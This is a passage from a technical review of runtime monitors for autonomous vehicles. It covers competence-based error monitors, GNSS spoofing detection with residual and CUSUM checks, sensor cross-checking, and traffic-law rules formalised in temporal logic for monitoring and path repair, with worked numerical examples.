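Because the definition includes the model f, replacing the model changes what counts as normal. Suppose a car's first pedestrian detector misses people carrying umbrellas, and its replacement finds them but misses people in wheelchairs. The ideal monitor for the first model flags images with umbrellas and accepts those with wheelchairs, and the ideal monitor for the second does the reverse. This can happen even if the street scenes and the training data stay the same. An ideal detector of unfamiliar data would not change, since its definition refers only to the data. Under the competence standard, developers would have to re-evaluate the monitor after every model update.

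Defining normal by model scope also avoids having to decide where unfamiliarity begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. People can reasonably disagree about whether the brightened images are out-of-distribution, but much less about whether the classifier labelled a given image correctly.

Driving software still needs a tolerance because few of its outputs are exactly right. An object detector draws a box around each object, and engineers score the box by dividing its overlap with the true box by the total area the two cover. A common minimum score is 0.5, but Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 for their landing system, where location matters more, so a detection that scores 0.6 would meet the common standard but not theirs. They also count a whole image as wrong if the model misses one object or detects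 one that isn't there.

Under model scope, a detector does not flag strange inputs that the model handles correctly. If a car comes the wrong way down a motorway and the perception model correctly reports its position and direction, the input counts as normal. That is reasonable for a perception monitor, since the planner has the information it needs, but a developer who wants to collect dangerous encounters would need a different detector.

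### Judging correctness without the answer

Nobody can build the ideal monitor, because it would need the true answer for every input. Dario and colleagues call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" for this reason. A car with a reliable source of true answers could use those instead of the model. Every practical monitor therefore measures a proxy, something that tends to accompany errors. Dario and colleagues sort these proxies into four families, each of which misses some errors.

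| Proxy | What the monitor measures | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's own score for its answer | A confident mistake |
| Internal features | Distance from the features that accompanied correct answers | A mistake with similar features |
| Uncertainty | Disagreement between several models, or between repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off | A mistake that all of them make |
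| Consistency | Whether objects have plausible sizes and positions and persist from frame to frame | A steady, plausible mistake |

Li and colleagues' example of a network that confidently labels a dog a truck falls into the first blind spot.

Many of these techniques also appear in detectors that use recorded driving as the standard. Guérin and colleagues see no difference in the algorithms, only in how researchers score them. One test counts a flag as correct when the data is unfamiliar, the other when the model's answer is wrong. In their image classification experiments, very good scores on the first test could give a false impression of safety. Dario and colleagues also separate the two kinds of monitor by the data they use. If a monitor uses the model's features or output, a flag may come from a strange model input or from the model's error on an ordinary one, so they class it as a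 monitor of model scope. By that rule, Schmidt and colleagues' distance detector belongs in this section, although it was meant to find images unlike the training data.

Defining normal by competence may change which examples belong in the stored description of normal. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out any training example that the model gets wrong, because a monitor that learns to accept such examples will accept similar mistakes on the road. Dario and colleagues follow this advice and store features only from correct detections.

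### Errors that affect the vehicle's decisions

Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should estimate how an error will affect the decisions of the whole system, because not every error matters. In their example, a delivery drone's failure to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to cause a collision than a failure to detect a nearby tree, though both inputs lie outside the model's scope. On a road, mistaking a parked van for a parked lorry will rarely change the planned path, but mistaking a pedestrian for a litter bin could.

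How much an error matters also depends on when it happens. At high speed, one missed detection may make it impossible to avoid an obstacle, whereas a slower vehicle might have time to correct the mistake with the next image. Errors also tend to come in runs, because a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, and a model that performs poorly in fog will do so in frame after frame. Sinha and colleagues therefore ask how many consecutive misses a system can tolerate, and how a monitor could recognise the problem in time.

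This version of competence probably matters most to passengers, but it is harder to estimate than model scope because the monitor has to estimate how much the right answer would have changed the planner's decision, without having that answer. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues described the early methods as often heuristic, not directed at the system's goals, or impossible to verify once conditions shift.

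A system-level monitor is designed not to flag harmless errors. That is sensible while the car is driving, but a developer who relied on its flags to choose what to fix might not learn of a weakness until it affected one of the car's decisions.

### Features that an answer depends on

A model can give a confident answer without having found anything relevant in the image. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose to detect this by checking whether the model's internal features contain what its answer depends on. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. The method has four steps:

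1. The network describes each small patch of an image with 384 numbers. An algorithm finds 512 recurring patterns in these descriptions, which the researchers call atoms, and approximates each patch with eight of them.
2. The images come from four sources, a flight simulator and three providers of satellite or map imagery. The researchers measure how much each atom's frequency varies between sources. They class the steadier half of the atoms as content, such as runway edges, and the other half as style, such as the colours of one image provider.
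3. They estimate how much the network's answer relies on each atom. About 82% of the total falls on content.
4. During operation, a monitor records whether each atom is active (aⱼ = 1) or not (aⱼ = 0) and calculates the probability that the image is in scope:

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and βⱼ ≥ 0

The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Because of the limits on b and βⱼ, the monitor favours rejection when no atoms are active, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely.

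The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using just 34 of the 512 atoms. But the images it had to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so no correct answer was possible. The result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, not that it can detect a corner in slightly the wrong place. An error of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

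Valentin and colleagues also use "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. For them, an input is in scope if the relevant features are present, whether or not the model's answer is right. Their results suggest that two networks can rely on relevant features to a similar degree but differ in accuracy. A second network, which was not pretrained on general images as the first was, relied on content about as much (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. A monitor of this kind would not flag mistakes the model made after finding the right features.

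### Anomalies defined by crashes

Under the hazard-based definition in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, competence depends only on outcomes. The practical argument for this definition is that abnormal driving can take countless forms but has only a few disastrous outcomes, which a simulator can label automatically.

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function, which scores each moment of driving, from examples of how a vehicle behaves. The researchers took a simulated driver, added different amounts of noise to its actions and ranked the resulting drives from worst to best. They then trained the reward function to give better drives higher totals. If R(τ) is the total reward for drive τ, the function's estimate of the probability that drive j is better than drive i is

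P(j better than i) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

Next, they trained a classifier on the vehicle's observations, actions and rewards at each step, with a label for whether the drive ended in a crash or off the road. They cut random lengths off the ends of the drives but kept the labels, so the classifier had to learn signs of trouble that appear well before the crash.

In tests on more than 14,000 simulated drives, the classifier detected 90.2% of anomalies, and 75.4% of its flags were correct. An older type of sequence network, trained on the same crash labels, detected 50.8% of anomalies, but 92.5% of its flags were correct.

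The test labels came from hand-written rules for zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane switching and driving too close, so these figures don't measure how well either network predicts crashes. The rule for sudden turns used a limit of 0.8 m/s² on sideways acceleration, taken from research on when passengers report discomfort. A driver who tailgates for an hour without crashing is normal under the paper's definition but anomalous in its test. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise bad driving habits from examples of crashes, which may be more useful than detecting anomalies as the paper defines them.

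Taken literally, the definition makes normality depend on luck. Running a red light at an empty junction is normal, but the same manoeuvre is an anomaly if the car hits a cyclist. A trained classifier is less crude because it can learn which kinds of behaviour often end in a crash and flag them even when no crash follows. It still has no basis for flagging behaviour that is wrong but rarely causes a crash. For example, a monitor trained only on crashes would probably not flag a car that waited behind a fallen tree all afternoon, because the car would hit nothing and stay on the road.

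## Normal as agreement with physics and independent sensors

A car can't jump three metres sideways between two camera frames, so if its position readings show such a jump, the readings are wrong. This holds whether or not the developer has ever recorded such a jump or the car's software could cope with one. Two sensors that observe the same scene can also be checked against each other. If the lidar detects a wall 20 metres ahead and the radar detects no obstacle there, at least one of them is wrong.

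This standard appeals to security engineers because it needs no list of known attacks. Solaas and colleagues explain that the simplest intrusion detection systems (software that looks for attacks) compare incoming data with stored examples of past attacks, so an attacker can evade them with a small change. An anomaly-based system compares the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, consider this approach better at catching new attacks, but they warn that an accurate model of normal is hard to build and that errors in it cause false alarms and missed detections. The equations of motion are attractive here because engineers already know them and don't have to infer them from recordings.

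### Residuals

The monitor takes the car's last known position, speed and heading, and uses a motion model to predict its state a moment later. It then compares the prediction with the measurement and flags an anomaly if the difference, called the residual, is large or persistent.

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, apply this to satellite positioning. They want to detect spoofing, in which counterfeit signals mislead a receiver about where it is. At each time step, their monitor works out how far the car moved, and in what direction, from two consecutive satellite positions (Δpᵍ) and from the onboard motion sensors (Δpᵘ). The residual is

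r = Δpᵍ − Δpᵘ

Sensor noise means that r is almost never zero, and half a metre of mismatch means more with a precise receiver than with a poor one. The monitor therefore scales the residual by its usual variation, which a matrix Σ describes for both directions on the ground:

e = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

In one dimension, e is (r/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the normal residual. A monitor that flags any e above a threshold is a chi-squared detector, one of several types listed in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025).

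A chi-squared detector judges one moment at a time. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) warns that sensor noise can give it a high rate of false alarms. Raising the threshold to avoid them leaves more room for an attack that moves the position slowly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector deals with slow attacks by adding up residuals over time, after subtracting a small allowance b from each. For drift in one direction, the rule is

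Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − b), with a flag when S ≥ τ

Ordinary noise is negative about as often as positive, so it mostly cancels out, and b pulls the sum back towards zero. A steady mismatch larger than b keeps adding to the sum.

### A slowly drifting position

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 20 metres a second and receives one satellite position per second. Noise normally keeps the sideways residual within about 0.4 metres. A single-step check flags any residual above 1 metre, and a CUSUM check uses b = 0.2 metres and τ = 2 metres. A false signal then shifts the reported position a further 0.5 metres to the left every second. If we ignore noise, the checks behave as follows.

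| Seconds since the drift began | Residual in this step | Single-step check | Cumulative sum | Total error in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | Pass | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | Pass | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | Pass | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 6 | 0.5 m | Pass | 1.8 m | 3.0 m |
| 7 | 0.5 m | Pass | 2.1 m (flag) | 3.5 m |

The single-step check passes every reading, however far the position drifts. The CUSUM check flags the drift after seven seconds, but by then the error is about the width of a lane and the car has travelled 140 metres. With τ set to 1 metre, the CUSUM check would flag the drift in the fourth second but raise more false alarms. Because of the allowance, a drift of 0.15 metres a second never builds up in the sum, although it puts the position 9 metres out after a minute. A comparison with a fixed landmark, such as a kerb on a map, would be better at catching a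 drift this slow.

The monitor by Sabir and colleagues uses a more elaborate sum, which adds up the amount by which e exceeds its normal median plus a tolerance and shrinks the old total at each step so that past evidence fades. A neural network then takes nine numbers, including the current residual, its rate of change and the accumulated sum, and estimates the probability of spoofing. The monitor raises an alarm only if this probability stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on one part of AV-GPS, a dataset from real driving.

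A companion paper by the same researchers, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), reports F1 scores of 0.954 and 0.978 on two parts of AV-GPS. One part contained two attacks, and the detector caught both within four time steps of their start. That is quick, but two attacks are very few for judging detection delay.

### A behaviour model for attacks on perception

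The laser experiment by Abrar and Hariri also starts from physics. They describe their model car with a dynamic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel. The model predicts changes in sideways speed and yaw rate from the steering angle and the car's current motion. Its predictions were distributed similarly to the measured values, so Abrar and Hariri used it to decide which quantities to record. They then trained seven standard classifiers on recorded rows labelled as normal or attack.

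The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In five rounds of testing, each on a fifth of the data held out from training, it classified 83.8% of rows correctly. It caught 89.4% of the attack rows, and 80.1% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 22% of the normal rows. After tuning the threshold, however, Abrar and Hariri reported false alarms on only 155 of 3,893 normal rows (3.98%) and no misses among 13,902 attack rows. The two results are hard to reconcile. The first is probably the better guide because it covers the whole dataset, while the second comes from a single test set in which 78% of the rows were attacks.

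Neither result shows that the method can detect an unknown attack, because the classifiers had trained on labelled examples of the same laser attack. The attack is also a weak test of physics-based detection. A car with a blinded depth camera may fail to brake for an obstacle, but it still moves as the bicycle model predicts, so a residual from that model should stay small. The classifiers more likely relied on other recorded quantities, such as the measured distance to the obstacle.

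Tsai and colleagues repeat these detection figures in 2026 and add a second kind of check. The car's computer calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the object-detection model and its settings, and compares it with a trusted copy. If the two differ, the car switches to a backup perception module and restores the original files. The check detected every act of tampering in the tests, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres a second. In one run it took 0.030 seconds to detect the change and another 0.002 to restore the files, but the computer ran the check only every one, three or five seconds, so detection would often take longer. In another run, the car still stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. This check defines normal as an exact match, a standard that readings from a noisy sensor cannot meet.

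### Checks against other sensors and other vehicles

Comparing sensors is useful only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Abrar and Hariri argue that several sensors of the same kind protect against random interference, but not against an attacker who knows how that kind of sensor works. Combining different kinds, such as camera and lidar, works well in ordinary conditions but can fail when an attack targets both.

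Sensors outside the car may provide a more independent reference. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing what a car detects with what nearby cars and roadside sensors detect. If a cyclist is in an area that three connected cars and two roadside units can all observe, there should be five detections. The monitor matches the detections, merges them into one model of the scene, and checks each car's object list against it. If the cyclist is missing from one list, that car can hand control to a fallback system.

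The proposal is still a concept. Castelino and colleagues report no results, but they plan to test it in a simulator by deleting objects from a car's list. They also note that a monitor on a roadside computer is independent of the car, but has access to less of its internal data and may respond too slowly. A monitor inside the car has better access, but has to process a potentially vast number of messages without taking computing power from the driving software.

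Outside references are also available only where other connected vehicles are within communication range. And the common model can be wrong. If a lorry hides a child from every sensor except those of one car, a simple majority vote would treat the only correct detection as false.

### Road users who depart from their predicted paths

A monitor can also predict how other road users will move and treat a large departure as an anomaly. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, do this with video from a single forward-facing camera. Their system, Xen, combines three detectors, which they call experts:

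- **Scene:** predicts the next video frame, and also tries to rebuild a map of the scene's depth and motion. It leaves colour out of the map so that an oddly painted car doesn't cause an alarm.
- **Interaction:** looks at pairs of road users for unusual relative motion, such as a gap that closes without enough braking.
- **Behaviour:** predicts where each road user will be in each of the next ten frames, which cover one second.

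The behaviour expert's anomaly score is the spread among its predictions of a road user's position, rather than a direct measure of prediction error. By the time a frame arrives, the expert has predicted the road user's position in that frame ten times, each time from a different earlier moment. The predictions agree if a car drives steadily, but if it swerves, those made before the swerve differ from those made after it. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, then merges the scores of all three experts.

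Ji and colleagues tested Xen on 1,490 dashcam videos of real traffic anomalies, most of them collisions. Xen reached an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.684 for the best earlier method. It did better when the car carrying the camera was involved in the anomaly (0.779) than when only other road users were (0.713), partly because distant vehicles take up little of the image.

These scores look low beside others in the field, partly because Ji and colleagues did not rescale the scores within each video to run from 0 to 1, a common step in earlier work that inflates results. In an example from the paper, two videos each have two normal frames followed by three anomalous ones. The scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first video, and 1.2, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.8 in the second. No single threshold separates normal from anomalous frames in both videos, and the AUROC is 0.75. After rescaling,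 it rises to 1. But a car can't rescale its scores this way while driving, because it would need the highest score of a drive that hasn't finished. Rescaling also gives every video a maximum score of 1, which helps only because every test video contains an anomaly.

Xen relies less on physics than a position check does, since a sudden swerve breaks no law of motion. A model can identify the swerve as unusual only if it has learned how people usually drive, so this kind of detector partly returns to recorded driving as its standard for normal. Ji and colleagues also report false alarms when the camera car itself makes an aggressive lane change. The view then changes so quickly that the frame prediction fails, and the score rises as much as it would in a real anomaly.

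### One residual, several causes

A residual shows that two things disagree, but not why. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lists four possible sources of abnormal sensor data: a faulty vehicle component, surroundings in which a healthy sensor can't work properly, a cyber-attack, and a faulty or badly designed sensor. The paper points out that several of these can produce the same symptom, so the data alone usually aren't enough to identify the cause.

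For example, suppose the car's satellite position changes steadily while the wheel sensors register no rotation. Someone may be spoofing the receiver, or the wheel sensors may have failed. The car may also be sliding on ice with its wheels locked, or it may be parked on a ferry with nothing wrong. All four situations could produce the same residual, but they need very different responses.

The review by Zhao and colleagues describes one partial remedy, active fault diagnosis, in which the system adds a small, known input and checks whether the vehicle responds as it should. The review includes a 2020 method for vehicle convoys that adds such an input only when ordinary driving doesn't reveal enough for a clear diagnosis.

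An attack is harder to detect if it changes both the satellite position and the motion readings so that they match, because the residual then stays near zero. Sabir and colleagues explicitly leave this case out and assume that the attacker can't alter the motion sensors. That assumption is reasonable for an attack by radio alone, but less so once the attacker has access to the car's internal network.

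A learned baseline can absorb anomalies from its training data, just as detectors trained on recorded driving can. Sabir and colleagues set their monitor's normal level from training samples that they assume are free of attacks. In the drift example, an engineer who calibrated the check on a car with a 0.5-metre error in every step might set b at 0.5 metres, and the false signal would then never raise the sum. Xen's training data consists of the frames before the anomaly begins in 3,275 anomaly videos, so risky driving that led up to a crash can also count as normal.

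### Injected anomalies and reported accuracy

Solaas and colleagues reviewed 203 studies and found that researchers rarely test detectors on naturally occurring anomalies. They also found several detectors with 100% accuracy, precision and recall on the most widely used dataset of attacks on a car's internal network, but that dataset contains only four types of attack.

| Origin of the anomalies | Studies |
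|---|---|
| Random changes to recorded data | 48 |
| Attacks that researchers staged while recording | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| Anomalies generated by an algorithm or model | 24 |
| Real anomalies, mostly potholes and other road damage | 11 |
| No clear explanation | 50 |

About half of the studies used random, simulated or generated anomalies. None used a dataset containing a real attack that happened outside a test, and Solaas and colleagues found no model that researchers had tried in real-world use.

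Injection gives exact labels, and waiting for enough real attacks to build a test set is impractical. But it also lets the researcher decide how hard the test is. If someone tested the two position checks above by adding random 5-metre jumps, both would score perfectly, even though one of them can't detect the slow drift at all.

Only 18 of the 203 studies reported how long detection took, and their figures ranged from 0.06 milliseconds to 6 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 120 metres in 6 seconds.

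## Normal as compliance with traffic law

A car can run a red light while moving in a physically possible way, and its sensor readings may all be consistent. To flag this, a monitor needs a standard for what drivers may do, and traffic law already provides one.

Legislatures and courts decide traffic law, so developers can't adjust this standard to suit their product, and it doesn't change when they collect more data or update a model. Anyone can read it, and it applies to every vehicle on the road. A monitor can also report which rule the car broke, for instance that it followed another vehicle too closely, contrary to section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation. An engineer, a regulator or a court can then check the finding. The law also covers conduct that a crash-based standard misses, such as tailgating.

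Compliance also makes a car easier to anticipate. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that predictions of how other road users will move rely largely on the assumption that they obey the rules.

Traffic law may be too vague for a computer to check. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases despite a lack of evidence, whereas an autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it and can apply exact rules. This only partly solves the problem, because a recording can show that the gap to the car ahead was 28 metres but not how large the law required it to be, so someone still has to choose a minimum gap.

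### Turning an article of law into a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues work in four steps, the first of which is to collect the legal sources. For the rule on following distance, these are section 4(1) of the German regulation and the matching article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their own traffic codes on. For other rules, they also draw on court decisions and a legal commentary.

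Next they restate the rule in plain language, including when it applies, so that lawyers can check it before it is translated into logic. The ego vehicle must keep enough distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one of them suddenly stops. If another car cuts in and leaves too little distance, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore the gap.

The third step defines predicates, which are true-or-false statements that software can compute from positions and speeds. "In front of", for example, is true when the other car's rear is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front. The last step combines the predicates in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. Slightly simplified, the result is

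G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ no cut-in during the last 3 seconds ⇒ safe distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The left side determines when the rule applies, and the right side is what the rule requires.

The translation can change the meaning of the law. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use a formula for article 38(3) of China's road safety regulations. The article prohibits vehicles from passing a red light but lets them turn right if they don't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. In simplified form, with speeds in metres per second, the formula has two parts:

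red ∧ within 2 m of the stop line or junction ∧ not turning right ⇒ ◇[0,3] (speed < 0.5)

red ∧ within 2 m of the stop line or junction ∧ turning right ∧ nobody with priority within 20 m ⇒ ◇[0,2] (speed > 0.5)

The symbol ◇[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". None of the numbers is in the article. Sun and colleagues explain that such constants make the law less vague, and engineers can change them.

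The second part is stricter than the article, which permits a right turn on red but doesn't require one. A car that waits for green violates the formula after two seconds. The first part is looser than the article. Read literally, it allows a car to cross the line on red and stop in the middle of the junction within three seconds. A lawyer would probably catch both problems in a plain-language version, which is a good argument for Maierhofer and colleagues' second step.

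### Robustness values and the safe distance

A formula can give more than a yes or no. In signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, each rule has a robustness value ρ, a signed number that says by how much the vehicle satisfies the rule (positive) or violates it (negative). For following distance, ρ is the actual gap minus the required gap. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the required gap from the ego vehicle's speed vₑ, its reaction time t, the leader's speed vₗ, and the hardest braking each car can manage, aₑ and aₗ:

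d = vₑt + vₑ²/(2aₑ) − vₗ²/(2aₗ)

The first term is the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake. The second is its braking distance, and the third is the leader's.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds. The required gap is

d = 15 + 56.25 − 39.06 = 32.2 m

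If the actual gap is 28 metres, ρ = 28 − 32.2 = −4.2 metres. A true-or-false check would give the same answer for a gap of 5 metres, but the robustness value would then be −27.2 metres. A small positive value shows that a car is close to breaking the rule.

For the same traffic and the same article, the result depends heavily on the assumptions about braking and reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 10 m/s², and that the car ahead can brake slightly harder, at 10.5 m/s². With those values the required gap is only 24.2 metres, so the 28-metre gap scores +3.8 and is lawful.

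To score a whole rule, the monitor combines the values of its parts:

ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)

ρ(A and B) = the lower of ρ(A) and ρ(B)

ρ(A or B) = the higher of ρ(A) and ρ(B)

ρ(always A) = the lowest ρ(A) at any moment

"If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so it takes the higher of −ρ(A) and ρ(B).

These operations can compare unlike quantities. If the example had no exception for cut-ins and the ego vehicle had to move 2.8 metres sideways to leave the leader's lane, the condition "same lane and in front" would score 2.8, the lower of 2.8 and 28. The whole rule would then score −2.8, the higher of −2.8 and −4.2, because leaving the lane would take a shorter move than dropping back.

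Gressenbuch and Althoff scale each quantity by a typical range, 200 metres along the road and 20 metres across it. The two candidates become −0.14 and −0.021, so the rule's robustness value is −0.021 and the following distance now determines the result. The verdict is still "violated", but the margin depends on the scaling, so an engineer has to set any threshold on the robustness value for a particular version of the formula.

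### German motorway rules and 2,500 recorded vehicles

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote nine motorway rules in this way and checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic recorded by drone. The check needs only a vehicle's movements and surroundings, so it works the same way for a human driver and any planning software.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
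|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Don't brake hard without a reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.79% |
| Don't overtake on the right, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Don't stop | 100% |
| Don't reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in a jam | 100% |
| All eight | 36.56% |

The low rate of compliance with the safe distance rule is striking because the assumptions are lenient. Few people react in 0.3 seconds, and a longer assumed reaction time would have increased the required gap and put more drivers in violation. Each recording also lasts only several seconds, so the share of drivers who break a rule at some point in a whole journey is probably higher. If normal means compliance with traffic law, a detector is correct to flag nearly two thirds of drivers, however ordinary their driving.

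The three perfect scores show only that these formulas don't flag ordinary driving. No vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or blocked an emergency lane, so the test couldn't show whether the formulas would catch a violation. The high score for not impeding traffic is partly due to the compliance threshold, the number used to make a vague legal phrase checkable. Where no speed limit applies, a car counts as slow only below about 78 km/h.

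One formula was also faulty. The original braking rule limited the difference between the ego vehicle's acceleration and that of the car ahead to 2 m/s². If the car ahead speeds up at 2 m/s² while the ego vehicle slows at 0.5 m/s², the difference is 2.5 m/s², and the rule classes gentle braking as a violation. Gressenbuch and Althoff corrected this by always permitting braking gentler than 2 m/s². Other researchers could find and fix the error because the rule was written as a formula.

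### Predicting violations

If a monitor flags another driver only after they have run a red light, the ego vehicle may not have time to avoid a collision. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore trained neural networks to predict violations up to four seconds ahead from 1.6 seconds of a vehicle's past movement. The networks' inputs were the robustness values of the rule and its predicates, along with the vehicles' positions and speeds. For comparison, the researchers built a system that predicted each vehicle's path and then checked it against the rules.

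In a test of three rules on the same motorway dataset, vehicles exceeded the speed limit in 36.65% of all time steps, followed too closely in 11.47%, and braked without a reason in 0.02%.

The networks predicted speeding best, and their accuracy hardly fell over the four seconds. But a car speeding on a motorway will usually still be speeding four seconds later, and the comparison system did equally well. For following distance, the networks beat the comparison system, though their accuracy declined for predictions further ahead. The robustness values of the predicates helped, since the best set of inputs for every rule included them.

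Unnecessary braking was much harder to predict. The networks could predict some cases in the first two seconds and almost none after that. Gressenbuch and Althoff attribute this to the very small number of examples in the training data and to the fact that braking without a reason has, by definition, no visible cause. The violations for which a warning would be most valuable, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road, may be hard to predict for the same reasons, but this can't be tested on a motorway dataset.

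A monitor can also predict violations by the ego vehicle. *ProbGuard* (2025) converts traffic-law formulas into a form that supports probability estimates. One of its examples requires a car to move off within 100 time units after the light turns green if no obstacle is in the way, so a stationary car can be heading for a violation.

### Changing a planned path

Sun and colleagues' REDriver goes further and alters the ego vehicle's planned path before the vehicle breaks a rule. They added it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, between the path-planning software and the software that steers and brakes. For each planned path, REDriver calculates a robustness value with respect to the traffic rules. If the value is at or below a threshold θ, REDriver changes the path.

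In one worked example, the ego vehicle approaches a light that is about to change. The planner predicts yellow in two seconds and red in eight, and its path would take the car 0.75 metres past the stop line by then.

| Time | Light | Distance to the stop line | Robustness value up to that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Green | 44 m | 42 |
| 2 s | Yellow | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 s | Yellow | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
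| 6 s | Yellow | 8.15 m | 6.15 |
| 8 s | Red | −0.75 m | 0 (violation) |

With θ = 10, the robustness value first falls below the threshold at six seconds. REDriver then calculates a gradient for each variable the car can control, which is how much the robustness value would change if that variable changed slightly. Distance to the stop line has the largest gradient, 0.5, so REDriver moves the six-second point back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres. The robustness value at that point rises from 6.15 to 13.85.

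REDriver doesn't change the other points, so on the new path the car covers 3.3 metres between four and six seconds and 16.6 metres in the next two. A physics-based monitor might well flag this. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and don't model how position and speed depend on each other. They note that Apollo keeps producing new paths, so the changes don't accumulate.

REDriver was tested in a simulator on situations in which Apollo was already known to break Chinese traffic law. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which Apollo 7.0 complied with traffic-light rules at three junctions.

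| Junction | Apollo alone | With REDriver, θ = 0 | With REDriver, best θ | With REDriver, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

The improvement at the first two junctions is large, and every threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 gave at least 85 successful runs at both. Performance fell sharply above that range because many lawful paths have a robustness value of exactly 1, so with θ = 1 REDriver began changing paths that needed no repair. At the single-direction junction, it changed 3.6% of planned paths with θ = 0.9 and 42.6% with θ = 1.

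Apollo's violations at these two junctions came from excessive caution. It sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to go, and REDriver made it drive on. At the T-junction, heavy traffic led Apollo to issue emergency stop commands, which take priority over the planned path, so REDriver often had no effect. That priority seems right, because a monitor that makes a stopped car enter a junction must be correct that the junction is clear, and the car may have stopped for a good reason.

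Across a wider set of 14 rules and sub-rules, REDriver raised compliance to more than half of all runs for seven of them. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures on the other seven to the simulator, which ignored commands such as switching on the fog lights. Checking and repairing a path took less than 12 milliseconds in the slowest case, so speed was not a problem.

### A monitor for amber lights

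Amber lights are difficult because the right action depends on the car's speed and position. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) bases its monitor on two distances. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X₀ is the greatest distance from which it can clear the junction before the light turns red. When X₀ is smaller than X_C, a car between the two is in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, where it can neither stop safely nor clear the junction in time.

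Suppose a car approaches a 15-metre-wide junction at 70 km/h, the amber light lasts three seconds, and the car brakes smoothly at 3 m/s². Ignoring reaction time and the length of the car, it needs 63 metres to stop, and it can clear the junction before the light turns red only if it is within 43 metres when amber begins. If the car is 50 metres away at that moment, it is in the dilemma zone because it can neither stop in time nor clear the junction.

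The monitor's rules depend on how far away the car is when the light turns amber. A car within X₀ may continue, a car between X₀ and X_C must make an emergency stop, and a car further away must brake progressively. Requiring an emergency stop in the dilemma zone is an engineering decision, and it exposes the car to a collision from behind.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor only in simulation, on straight roads, with the car controlled manually instead of by driving software. Across 100 runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds and the car committed no violations.

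A second experiment placed traffic lights at 27 distances from 1 to 85 metres, with one run at each distance. The monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 metres away and none beyond that. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 76 metres from about 88 km/h, so this range is adequate in a town but would be too short on a fast main road.

The more serious weakness appeared close to the junction, where the monitor mistook lights for other lanes or directions for the car's own:

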